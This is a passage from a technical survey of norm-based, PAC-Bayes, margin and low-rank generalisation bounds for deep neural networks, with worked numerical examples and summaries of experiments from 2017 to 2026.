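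The proof carries the conditions over one at a time. Small random changes to the first layer's weights barely affect its values on any input, so the noisy network satisfies the first layer's conditions almost whenever the original does. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to the noisy network and shows that these conditions hold on most new inputs as well. On those inputs, the first layer's units do not switch, so the second layer's values also change little, and the same argument applies to the second layer's conditions. The last condition is the margin itself. Each step adds to the bound, which is why it contains a factor of L:

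true error ≤ margin error at γ + (L/√n) × (distance of the weights from their initial values)/τ

up to constants and logarithms. Here τ is the largest standard deviation of the noise for which the argument works, and 1/τ is √h times the largest of five measured terms.

On MNIST, with networks of width 40, four of the five terms typically lay between 1 and 100 and grew exponentially with depth L, roughly as 1.57^L. The corresponding term in the 2017 bound, which contains the spectral product, grew as 2.15^L and reached values between 1,000 and 100,000. Over 28 layers, this difference in growth rates amounts to a factor of about 6,600.

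The fifth term is inversely proportional to the smallest pre-activation on the training data. With many units and many examples, some pre-activation is almost certain to be close to zero, so this term can be arbitrarily large. It made the full bound orders of magnitude larger than the spectral bounds in most experiments, although the full bound was smaller for networks with 28 layers. When Nagarajan and Kolter ignored the half of the units with the smallest pre-activations for each input, the term fell to about 100. No theorem justifies leaving those units out, but the drop shows that they account for most of the term's size.

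### Building the measurements into the loss

In the same month, *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) obtained a bound without the condition on pre-activations by using smooth activations instead of the ReLU. It started from the covering argument of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which uses products of norms to limit both the size of each layer's input and the Lipschitz constant of the layers above it. Both quantities may be small on the training data, but the standard theorems require a class of networks fixed in advance, and a class chosen for its behaviour on the training data depends on that data.

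Wei and Ma therefore changed the loss and left the class fixed. For each measured quantity, such as the norm of a Jacobian, they set a limit κ and define a factor that is 1 up to κ, falls in a straight line to 0 at 2κ and stays there. The new loss is

1 − (1 − old loss) × (product of all the factors)

If an example has a loss of 0.2 and one Jacobian norm of 1.5κ, its factor is 0.5 and the new loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The new loss is never below the old one, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the expected value of the old loss, as with the ramp loss. If every limit holds on the training data, the training loss does not change. Wherever a quantity exceeds twice its limit, the new loss is always 1, so the network's behaviour there no longer adds to its capacity.

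The factors depend on the weights and must not vary too steeply with them. Wei and Ma ensured this by limiting the Jacobian between every pair of layers. Limiting only the Jacobians from each layer to the output is not enough, because each of these is a product of many matrices. With every pair limited, the Lipschitz constants of the new loss are polynomials in the limits, with no product over all layers.

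Let J be the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between layers and T the length of the longest input or hidden-layer vector, both measured on the training data and both at least 1. For a network with no training errors and a smallest margin of γ, the main term of the simplified bound is, up to logarithms,

(J/γ + L³J²) × T × (1 + b₁^(2/3) + … + b_L^(2/3))^(3/2) / √n

where b_i is the (2,1) norm of layer i. A further term depends on the sums of the absolute weights. In the 20-layer example, J is 2, because the Jacobian across any odd number of layers has norm 2. With γ = 1, and ignoring the requirement for smooth activations, the expression in the first bracket is about 32,000, compared with a spectral product of about one million. The factor L³ cancels much of the gain, though Wei and Ma's full theorem is more precise because it uses the separate Jacobian norms instead of their maximum.

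They report that their measure does not grow exponentially with depth for WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The measure's leading term was far larger in a network trained without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's values during training and usually lowers test error. Directly penalising large Jacobians reduced the test error from 10.44 to 8.25 per cent when training used no altered copies of the images, and from 5.98 to 5.46 per cent with a low learning rate.

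### A margin measured at every layer

The augmented loss makes the proof long. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, gave a simpler proof by replacing the output margin with an all-layer margin, which measures how much one must disturb the whole network to change a correct prediction.

Suppose layer i computes a function f_i, which includes its activation. Choose a vector δ_i for each layer and add it to the layer's output, scaled by the length of the layer's input:

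z_i = f_i(z_{i−1}) + δ_i·‖z_{i−1}‖, starting from z₀ = x

The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) for which the network no longer predicts y. It is zero if the network already misclassifies x. For a two-class linear classifier and an input of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

In the 20-layer example, suppose the larger output determines the class. The network maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 0), so the ordinary margin is 1, and dividing it by the spectral product gives about one millionth. The all-layer margin is about 0.1. Relative to the signal, a disturbance at one layer at most doubles by the time it reaches the output, so changing the prediction takes a disturbance of about 0.02 or more at each of the 20 layers.

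The proof is short because a change in a layer's weights has the same effect as a disturbance. Suppose we replace every layer f_i with a similar function g_i. Take the smallest disturbance that makes the original network fail, and add to each δ_i the difference between the outputs of f_i and g_i, divided by the length of the layer's input. The new network then has exactly the same values as the original at every layer, so it fails too. If f_i and g_i differ by at most ε_i times the length of their input, the all-layer margin therefore changes by at most

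√(ε₁² + … + ε_L²)

No spectral norm multiplies these errors. We can cover each layer separately, and the logarithms of the covering numbers add up. If the logarithm for layer i is at most C_i²/ε_i², choosing the ε_i well gives (C₁ + … + C_L)²/ε² for the whole network. For networks with no training errors, this leads to the bound

true error ≤ constant × ln²(n) × ((C₁ + … + C_L)/√n) × √(average of 1/m² over the training examples)

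plus a term of order ln(n/δ)/n. Up to a logarithm of the width, C_i can be the sum of the layer's absolute weights, which is 2.5 for each layer in the example. If every training example had an all-layer margin of 0.1, the ratio of complexity to margin would be 50/0.1 = 500, well below the spectral product of one million.

The bound applies to ReLU networks and needs no condition on pre-activations. Computing m exactly means finding the smallest disturbance across all layers at once, which is probably too hard for a large network. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma give a lower bound on m that we can compute from the Jacobians, the hidden-layer sizes and the output margin. It combines the three quantities for each example, whereas their earlier theorem combines the worst value of each over the training set. But the new theorem has a worse dependence on the weights, because it replaces the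 (2,1) norm with a larger quantity.

The experiments tested a training method based on the theory. At each step, the method finds a disturbance of the hidden layers that increases the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance. The table gives the best validation error, in per cent, from a single run with a 28-layer WideResNet.

| Training data | Ordinary training | All-layer margin method |
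|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10, no altered copies of images | 8.28 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per cent random labels | 8.17 | 6.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.85 | 17.78 |

Dropout, which disturbs hidden layers by randomly switching off units, did not give the same improvement. These results suggest that the all-layer margin is a useful target for training, but they do not measure the size of the bound.

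### Capacity around a single trained network

The bounds so far add measurements to an argument about a whole class of networks. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own capacity instead. Before seeing the data, choose a prior over networks, as for a PAC-Bayes bound. Let π(f, ε) be the probability that a network drawn from the prior lies within a distance ε of the trained network f. The distance between two networks is the average difference between their losses on the training data plus the expected difference on new data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f and every ε satisfy

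true loss − training loss ≤ C × [ε + √(ln(1/π(f, ε))/n) + √(ln(2·ln(2n)/δ)/n)]

for some constant C. If the prior gives M classifiers equal probability, setting ε to zero gives ln M, as in the bound for finite classes. A covering number would have to allow for the network with the fewest neighbours in the class. Here only the neighbourhood of f matters, and it can be large if many different weight settings produce almost the same losses.

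To estimate the neighbourhood's size, Li and Xu change the weights one layer at a time. The effect of a change in layer i depends on the values that enter this layer in the trained network. If these values occupy only a few directions, changing the weights in any other direction has no effect. The effective dimension r_i roughly counts the directions in which a change can affect the output noticeably. If h_i is the width of layer i and h₀ is the input dimension d, the gap is then roughly at most

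√(((h₁ + h₀)·r₁ + … + (h_L + h_{L−1})·r_L)/n)

Counting weights would give h_i·h_{i−1} for each layer. The term h_i·r_i accounts for specifying the weights within the r_i relevant directions. The term h_{i−1}·r_i accounts for specifying the directions themselves, which are not known when the prior is chosen. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 13 relevant directions, the two terms add up to about 106,000, whereas the layer has 16.8 million weights.

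The main theorem makes this precise for fully connected networks. Let the loss change by at most β times any change in the output. For the ramp loss, β is 2/γ, which is how the margin enters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose weights have a total Euclidean length of at most R satisfies

true loss − training loss ≤ C × [β·(α + (1/√n) × ∫ √D(W, cε) dε) + √(ln(2·ln(2n)/δ)/n)]

where the integral runs from α to 1/β, α can be any number in that range from zero upwards, and c is a constant. D(W, ε) is what Li and Xu call the Riemannian dimension. It is the sum over layers in the rough formula, with each effective dimension measured at accuracy ε, plus small logarithmic terms.

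The spectral norms can still serve as limits on how much the later layers amplify a change, but they now appear inside a logarithm. If the layers' inputs occupy few directions, a spectral product of one million contributes a factor of about 14 for each direction. Replacing ln x with the larger quantity x gives a bound with a product of spectral norms, similar to those of 2017, so the new bound can be exponentially smaller than those.

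However, D depends on the hidden-layer values for new data as well as the training data, so nobody can compute it from the training set alone. A second theorem uses only the training data, but it assumes that new data do not produce much larger values in the directions that matter on the training data, and that their effect in all other directions stays below the accuracy ε. Whether this condition follows from simpler properties of trained networks is an open problem.

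The experiments used the training-data version for fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each type.

| Network | Weights | Riemannian dimension | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 2.05% |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 114.9 million | 48.0 million | 2.10% |
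| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.52% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 5.76% |

For the widest fully connected network, the spectral measure of Bartlett and colleagues was 1.5 × 10¹⁶, about 300 million times the Riemannian dimension. The Riemannian dimension also fell as the networks grew. In the widest network, the inputs to the later hidden layers had an effective rank (a simple count of the relevant directions) of only 12 to 22 out of 4,096. These ranks fell sharply during training.

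The resulting bounds are still vacuous. For the widest network, √(48,000,000/60,000) is about 28, and in every other network tested the Riemannian dimension exceeded the number of weights. The dimension also does not follow the generalisation gap closely on MNIST, where it fell steadily with width while the gap showed no clear trend. The residual networks match the theory better, since the larger ones mostly had a smaller dimension and a smaller gap, but the theorem does not cover their architecture. Li and Xu also used spectral products in place of the later layers' actual amplification, so sharper estimates could reduce the figures.

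### Rademacher complexity of an optimiser's updates

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, adapt Rademacher complexity to the training algorithm. Their "algorithmically adjusted" complexity holds the current weights fixed and considers all the updates that an optimiser, such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam, could make next. It measures how strongly the random error in a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples can correlate with those updates. They use this to derive a lower bound on how much one update reduces the expected loss. They also used estimates of the complexity to choose between stochastic gradient descent and Adam while fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and reached a lower loss after 100 updates than with either alone. The theory concerns single updates, so it does not bound the test error of a trained classifier or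 replace the spectral product in a margin bound.

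## Bounds that use initialisation, convolution and low rank, 2018 to 2026

General norm bounds cover every network whose weight matrices have norms within certain limits, and trained networks are only a small part of that class. Training starts from random weights and may end close to them, a convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position, and many trained weight matrices are approximately low-rank. Since 2018, researchers have used these properties to prove bounds that grow more slowly with width, image size or depth.

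### Staying close to the initial weights

Much of a trained weight matrix can be left over from its random initialisation. If each of 10,000 hidden units starts with a weight vector of length 1, the layer has a Frobenius norm of 100 before training. But Nagarajan and Kolter found, in *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), that the distance the weights move from initialisation during stochastic gradient descent does not depend on the width.

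The spectral bound of 2017 can already measure weights from their initial values, by using these as reference matrices, but its (2,1) norm adds up the changes of all the units in a layer. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, instead multiplied each unit's change by the unit's influence on the output. In a two-layer ReLU network, the unit capacity β_j is the distance of hidden unit j's incoming weights from their initial values, and the unit impact α_j is the length of its outgoing weight vector. For M classes, with limits on every α_j and β_j fixed in advance, the complexity term is at most a constant times

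(√M/(γn)) × [α₁(β₁‖X‖ + s₁) + … + α_h(β_h‖X‖ + s_h)]

Here s_j is the square root of the sum of unit j's squared initial pre-activations on the training examples.

This proof constrains each unit separately, whereas earlier proofs bounded whole layers through their Lipschitz constants. The network's largest correlation with random signs is therefore the sum of the units' largest correlations. Once contraction has removed the ReLU, each unit is a linear function whose weight vector can move up to a distance β_j from a fixed starting point. The s_j terms remain because the output layer can combine the hidden units' initial outputs even if no hidden weight moves.

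On CIFAR-10, both α_j and β_j shrank faster than 1/√h as the width h grew. Suppose there is one output, and α_j and β_j both equal 0.1 for every unit at width 100 and 0.008 at width 10,000. Shrinking at the rate 1/√h would give 0.01 at the larger width.

| Measure | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of α_jβ_j over the hidden units | 1 | 0.64 |
| (2,1) norm of the first layer's change × spectral norm of the output layer | 10 | 64 |

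The sum over units falls, while the corresponding term in the spectral bound rises more than sixfold.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, using networks with widths from 64 to 32,768 and no explicit regularisation. A width of 128 was enough for zero training error, but wider networks had lower test error. Their measure kept falling as the width grew, even for networks with about 100 million weights. The other norm-based measures fell at first and then rose considerably.

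The bound is vacuous because the measured capacity was much larger than the number of training examples. Making it hold for all values of α_j and β_j also adds a term of order √(h/n), which, ignoring constants and logarithms, is 0.81 at the largest width with 50,000 examples. A variant of the theorem removes this term for wide networks but slightly enlarges the main one. The conference version, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, claims more cautiously that the measure follows the test error within the range tested and "could partly explain" the advantage of wide networks.

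Neyshabur and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches the sum of α_jβ_j when the initial weights are zero. It implies that limiting only the spectral norms of a two-layer ReLU network leaves a factor of √h in the Rademacher complexity. To show this, Golowich and colleagues had needed a layer that outputs a maximum.

### When distance is not enough

For a layer followed by an arbitrary fixed Lipschitz function, limiting the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix keeps the number of examples needed finite at any width, though exponentially large. Magen and Shamir proved that limiting the matrix's distance from a fixed initial matrix W₀ does not guarantee this, even though moving the centre of a ball does not change its size. For a single weight vector, limiting the distance from initialisation does work.

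The construction shatters k points with margin γ, for any k and any γ up to 0.5. Every input has one coordinate that all the points share and one coordinate of its own. The initial matrix copies the input's own coordinate, scaled down, so the layer's output identifies the point. The layer also has one unit for each of the 2^k possible labellings. To produce a given labelling, one changes only the weight that connects the shared coordinate to that labelling's unit. The layer's output then encodes both the point and the labelling, and the Lipschitz function maps it to the right label.

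All these weight matrices lie within a Frobenius distance of √2 from W₀, whose spectral norm is only 2√2·γ, or 0.28 for γ = 0.1. But the Frobenius norm of W₀ grows as √k, which a limit centred on zero would not allow. The construction also needs a width of more than a billion units for 30 points.

An ordinary activation acts on each unit separately, so it cannot read the point and the labelling together. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir proved that distance from initialisation does control the complexity. Let b limit the length of the output weight vector, D the Frobenius distance from W₀ and S₀ the spectral norm of W₀, and let μ be the Lipschitz constant of the activation's slope. Reducing the Rademacher complexity to ε then takes, up to constants and logarithms, at most

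n = (1 + bB·[ρS₀ + (μ + ρ)·D·(1 + S₀B)])²/ε²

examples, whatever the width or input dimension. If b, B, ρ, μ, D and S₀ are all 1 and ε is 0.1, this is 3,600. The result does not cover the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Daniely and Granot had proved a bound in 2022 without the smoothness condition, but it grows logarithmically with the width and input dimension.

The negative result also shows that learning is possible without uniform convergence. Magen and Shamir gave a version of the construction in which the function after the layer is convex, like the usual losses for linear classifiers. Stochastic gradient descent can then find a matrix whose expected loss is within DK/√n of the best one, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and the inputs have length at most 1. With D = √2 and K = 1, getting within 0.1 takes 200 examples. But the class can shatter arbitrarily many points,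 so no uniform convergence bound independent of the matrix's size can explain why the algorithm works.

### Why a convolution looks larger than it is

A convolutional layer applies a small filter at many positions. Suppose a filter with weights 3 and 4 slides along a list of five numbers. It produces four outputs, and the matrix for this calculation has rows (3, 4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3, 4). Training adjusts only the two weights, but each weight is counted four times in a bound for general matrices.

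| Norm | Filter alone | Matrix, 4 positions | Matrix, 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 5 | 10 | 160 |
| (2,1) | 5 | 20 | 5,120 |
| Spectral | 5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The Frobenius norm of a convolutional layer's weight matrix grows with the square root of the number of positions where the filters are applied, and the (2,1) norm grows in proportion to that number. The spectral norm hardly changes. A higher-resolution image therefore makes the older bounds larger even if the filters stay the same.

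Two solutions appeared on the same day in May 2019. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, went back to counting weights, but counted each shared weight once. In their basic setting, inputs have length at most 1 and every layer's initial matrix has spectral norm 1. Let p be the number of weights and Δ the sum, over all layers, of the spectral norm of the change in the layer's matrix. If Δ is at least 5 and γ at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

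true error ≤ average ramp loss + C·√((p·(Δ + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. The number of pixels does not appear.

The proof bounds how strongly the loss depends on the weights. After training, a layer's spectral norm is at most 1 plus the size of its change, and the product of these norms over all layers is at most e^Δ. A small further change in the weights therefore changes the loss by at most e^Δ/γ times as much. A grid over the p weights that is fine enough for this sensitivity approximates every network in the class. It has roughly (e^Δ/γ)^p points, and the logarithm of this number is p·(Δ + ln(1/γ)), so the bound e^Δ on the product of spectral norms contributes only its logarithm, Δ, for each weight.

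Long and Sedghi compare the bounds on a network whose layers initially copy their input and whose training adds the same amount to every weight. For example, with five layers, 32 × 32 images with three channels, 3 × 3 filters and an increase of 1/9 per weight, the network has 405 weights and Δ is 15. If γ = 1 and n = 50,000, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the new penalty is 0.35, compared with about 23,000 for the spectral bound of 2017 and about 16 million for the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues.

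Real networks have far more weights. The small Inception network in the random-label experiments had 1.65 million, which makes √(p/n) 5.7. When Δ is below 5, Long and Sedghi's penalty is of order (Δ/γ)·√(p/n), so at γ = 1 it would be below 1 only for Δ less than about 0.17. Graf, Zeng and colleagues later proved a similar bound in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which limits each layer's Lipschitz constant directly instead of its distance from initialisation. Their bound also grows with √p and with the logarithm of the product of these constants.

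### Norm bounds that count each filter once

The other paper of May 2019 kept the dependence on norms. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, used the covering argument behind the spectral bound, but measured each filter once and each input by its largest patch, the part that a filter sees at one position. For a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, the convolutional layer's main contribution to the penalty, before dividing by √n, is about

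(length of the largest patch) × ((2,1) norm of the change in the filters) × √(positions after pooling) × a/γ

where a is the length of the largest weight vector of any class.

For the filter above with 1,024 positions, suppose the initial weights are zero, a = γ = 1 and the input has length 1, spread evenly over its coordinates. A patch of two numbers then has length 0.044, and the contribution is 0.044 × 5 × 32 ≈ 7, compared with 5,120 in the full-matrix version. If pooling reduces the positions to 64, the contribution falls to 1.8. If the input is concentrated in a single patch, the contribution without pooling is 160, which is still 32 times smaller than in the full-matrix version.

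The theorem also gives a better bound when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes whose weight vectors all have length 1, the last layer has a (2,1) norm of 1,000 but a Frobenius norm of about 32, and Ledent and colleagues need only the Frobenius norm. Their bound does not depend explicitly on the number of weights, but for deeper networks it again includes the product of spectral norms. They also give a version that replaces this product with measurements on the training data, using the augmented loss of Wei and Ma. Neither of the 2019 approaches is always better, since one bound grows with the number of weights and the other with the amplification through the layers.

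A different method uses only the fact that each unit is connected to a small patch. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti and colleagues obtained a bound in 2023 that multiplies the Frobenius norms of the filters and does not require weight sharing. Each layer adds a factor that depends on the patch size. For 3 × 3 patches this factor is 3, which gives 59,049 over ten layers.

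### Attention layers and sequence length

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share parameters across the positions of a sequence. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores at each position into nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from all the positions. The norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the vectors averaged, so the bound on the output's norm does not grow with the length of the sequence. The output's sensitivity to the scores does not grow with sequence length either, because changing every score by at most t changes the weights by at most 2t in total.

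A covering argument for attention therefore has to approximate the scores and vectors to the same accuracy at every position, which makes the number of examples needed grow only logarithmically with sequence length. Edelman, Goel and colleagues obtained norm-based bounds with this growth in *Inductive biases and variable creation in self-attention mechanisms* (2022). Going from 1,000 to a million positions doubles the logarithm, and so roughly doubles the number of examples needed. Trauger and Tewari removed the dependence on sequence length in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2024). Both papers' bounds still depend on the norms of the weight matrices, so even a bound that does not grow with sequence length can be vacuous.

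### Measuring approximate rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so it treats a tiny singular value the same as a large one. The Schatten p-norms give a more gradual measure if p is allowed to fall below 1, where they are called quasi-norms because they no longer satisfy the triangle inequality. For a matrix W with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … and spectral norm ‖W‖, define the soft rank

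r(p) = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)/‖W‖^p

At p = 2 this is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. The table compares two 100 × 100 matrices. Both have 10 and 5 as their largest singular values, and the remaining 98 are all 0.01 in the first matrix and zero in the second.

| p | 98 small values of 0.01 | 98 values of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the rank) | 100 | 2 |
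| 0.1 | 51 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Small values of p matter because weight decay in deep networks acts like a penalty with small p. If L linear layers without activations together compute a matrix A, the smallest possible sum of their squared weights is L times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For 20 layers the power is 0.1. This minimum is about 49 for a matrix whose only non-zero singular values are 10 and 5, and about 2,020 for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm spread evenly over 100 singular values. Related results hold for some networks with activations.

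### A bound between norms and parameter counting

Ledent, Alves and Lei turned this preference for low rank into a generalisation bound in 2025, in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. Let P be the product of the layers' spectral norms and activation constants, multiplied by the input size B, the depth L and 2/γ. With zero reference matrices and the same p for every layer, the generalisation gap for the ramp loss is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

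√((L/n) × [T₁ + … + T_L]) + √(L³/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where layer i, with soft rank r_i(p), contributes

T_i = P^(2p/(p+2)) × r_i(p)^(2/(p+2)) × (h_i + h_{i−1})^(1 + p/(p+2))

The bound holds for all p between 0 and 2 at once, and each layer can have its own p, so one can choose the best values after training.

At p = 0 the norms disappear from T_i, which becomes the rank times h_i + h_{i−1}. This is roughly the number of parameters needed to describe a matrix of that rank. As p increases, small singular values affect T_i less, but the norms affect it more. The table gives T_i for the 100 × 100 matrix with 98 small singular values.

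| p | P = 1 | P = 10 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,030 | 5,090 | 32,100 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 7,420 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 3,160 | 31,600 | 3.2 million |

Of these four values, the best p is 1 when P = 1, 0.5 when P = 10 and 0 when P = 1,000. When P is large, only exact low rank can therefore improve the bound, and counting the matrix's 10,000 entries would give a better one. Even at p = 2 the formula contains the width explicitly, so it never becomes a pure norm bound.

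To prove this, Ledent, Alves and Lei split the singular values of each weight matrix at a threshold. The values above it form a low-rank matrix, which they cover by counting parameters. The values below it form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, which they cover with a norm-based argument. In the example, a threshold of 1 gives a matrix of rank 2 and a remainder with a Frobenius norm of 0.1. The best threshold balances the two covering numbers, which produces the exponents in T_i. A version for convolutional networks counts each filter once.

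They evaluated the bound without constants and logarithms. On MNIST, they used networks with three non-linear hidden layers, 300 to 700 units wide. To encourage low rank, they placed four linear layers before each hidden layer and applied the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90 per cent or more. The generalisation gap stayed about constant as the width grew, and the new bounds grew more slowly than earlier ones.

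The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers. They held the spectral norm of every weight matrix at 1, where the matrix of a convolutional layer contains each filter weight only once. For moderate fixed values of p, the bounds grew in proportion to the width between 100 and 300 units, stayed roughly level up to 700, and rose again beyond 800. The bound of Graf and colleagues, which depends on the number of weights, grew in proportion to the width throughout. Optimising p often gave 0 for the convolutional layers and moderate values for the fully connected ones. Convolutional layers have few weights, and repeating the filters at every position gives the full matrix a larger spectral norm than the filters alone.

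These plots compare rates of growth and do not guarantee an error rate. The full theorem multiplies its main term by at least 480. For three 100 × 100 layers of rank one and n = 60,000, that constant makes the penalty about 48, before any logarithms are included. Ledent, Alves and Lei acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks.

### Low-rank weights or low-rank features

Li and Xu argued in 2026 that trained networks are simple in their features, the values that each layer passes to the next, and that a theory need not assume simple weights. For example, if a layer's weight matrix is the 100 × 100 identity but its inputs vary in only two directions, a bound based on the rank of the weights gives a parameter count of 100 × 200 = 20,000. Li and Xu's rough formula uses the effective rank of the inputs instead and gives 2 × 200 = 400.

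There is evidence of low rank in both weights and features. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) found that the singular values of a fully connected layer's weights fell off steeply in their CIFAR-10 networks, and more so in wider networks, although training limited only the spectral norms. They also found that smaller networks and some layers do not have low-rank weights. They list their reliance on low-rank weights as a limitation, because most research on the subject finds low rank in the features. Li and Xu found low-rank features in their wide MNIST networks, and in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 most layers' features had an effective rank close to zero.

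If the inputs to a layer span only r directions, some matrix of rank r has the same effect on them as the actual weights. New inputs may leave those directions, and the two matrices can then give different outputs, so the two theories are not equivalent. The training-data version of Li and Xu's bound relies on an assumption about new data. The weight-based bound doesn't need this assumption, because it uses the singular values of the weight matrix, which can be computed directly.

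Weights that stay close to their initial values are also unlikely to have low rank. A random initial matrix almost always has full rank, so a layer that hardly moves keeps many sizeable singular values, regardless of training. The 2025 theorem can instead measure the approximate rank of the change from the initial matrix, but Ledent, Alves and Lei report that using zero as the reference matrix typically gives smaller bounds.

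## Whether the bounds explain test error in practice, 2017 to 2026

Most of the bounds so far are too large to guarantee an error rate for a trained network. They could still help to explain generalisation if they correctly predicted which networks have smaller gaps between training and test error, and a better proof might make them smaller. Since 2017, researchers have computed the bounds on real networks, compared them with the measured gaps of thousands of networks, and asked whether proofs based on uniform convergence can explain generalisation.

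### How far above 1 the bounds are

On large networks, the complexity terms are much larger than 1. Even without constants and logarithms, the spectral term is about 500,000 for the widest MNIST network that Li and Xu tested, and Arora and colleagues' compression term is about 9 for VGG-19. Lei and Xie obtained norm-based bounds below 1 in 2026, but for networks with one hidden layer.

Optimising the noise instead of deriving it from norms can make PAC-Bayes bounds tighter. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy chose the noise for each weight by gradient descent on the bound, which allows more noise in weights that hardly affect the predictions. For small fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds were 16 to 22 per cent, while the test errors were about 3 per cent. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur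 and colleagues called this result encouraging but considered existing bounds too loose to capture how networks generalise.

Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee applies to a network with random weights, after extra training done only to improve the bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) report that bounds for the original deep network were generally large and grew exponentially with depth, while smaller bounds held only for a compressed, random or otherwise modified network.

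Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, obtained bounds below 1 by considering the functions a network computes instead of its weights. Let p be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights labels all n training examples correctly. Apart from smaller terms, their bound on the error is about ln(1/p)/n. If p is e^(−1,000) and n is 10,000, this is about 0.1. For random labels with two classes, where the true error is 0.5, the expression is typically at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the average of p over all 2ⁿ possible labellings is 2^(−n).

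In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image collections, the bound followed the changes in error between data sets, architectures and training set sizes. However, it misses the effect of width, and it cannot capture the effect of the optimiser because it does not depend on the training method. Computing the bound requires estimating p with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates very wide networks. The guarantee applies to a random function that fits the data, not to the particular network that training produces.

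A bound can also be small for reasons that have little to do with the original network. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined what they consider the tightest available bounds, the PAC-Bayes compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues (2022). These bounds add a complexity term to the training error of a compressed network. In the experiments, this training error was large and rose towards the compressed network's test error as n grew, whereas modern networks often make almost no training errors. The complexity term shrank because the bound divides the KL divergence by n, but the divergence itself hardly changed, so it did not reflect how the difficulty of the task changes with more data. Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound measures how well the network was compressed and does not explain why the original network generalises.

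A bound can be tight without explaining why an algorithm generalises. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that held-out data can always bound the true error, but that this gives little insight into why the algorithm generalises.

### Predicting the gap from margins at several layers

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tested how well training margins predict the generalisation gap. They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different widths and types of regularisation, and randomised 20 per cent of the labels for some of them. The gaps ranged from 1 to 35 per cent.

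Jiang and colleagues measured margins as approximate distances to the decision boundary, at the input and at three hidden layers. For example, if the correct class's output exceeds the next largest by 2, and moving a layer's values by one unit changes this difference by up to 4, the estimated distance at that layer is 2/4 = 0.5. They divided each distance by the spread of the layer's values so that rescaling the layers would not affect it. They then summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

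The table shows the share of the variation in the gap that each version of the formula explained. The last column gives this share for networks that were not used to fit the formula.

| Margins used | Fitted networks, adjusted | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | 0.70 |

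For residual networks, the four-layer formula explained 81% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CIFAR-100, again for networks not used in the fit. Hidden layers therefore contain information about generalisation that output margins do not, which supports the idea behind Wei and Ma's all-layer margin.

The formula is not a bound, though, and its coefficients come from the data rather than from theory. Some of the variation was also easy to predict, because the collection included networks trained on random labels and networks that strong regularisation had kept from fitting the training data.

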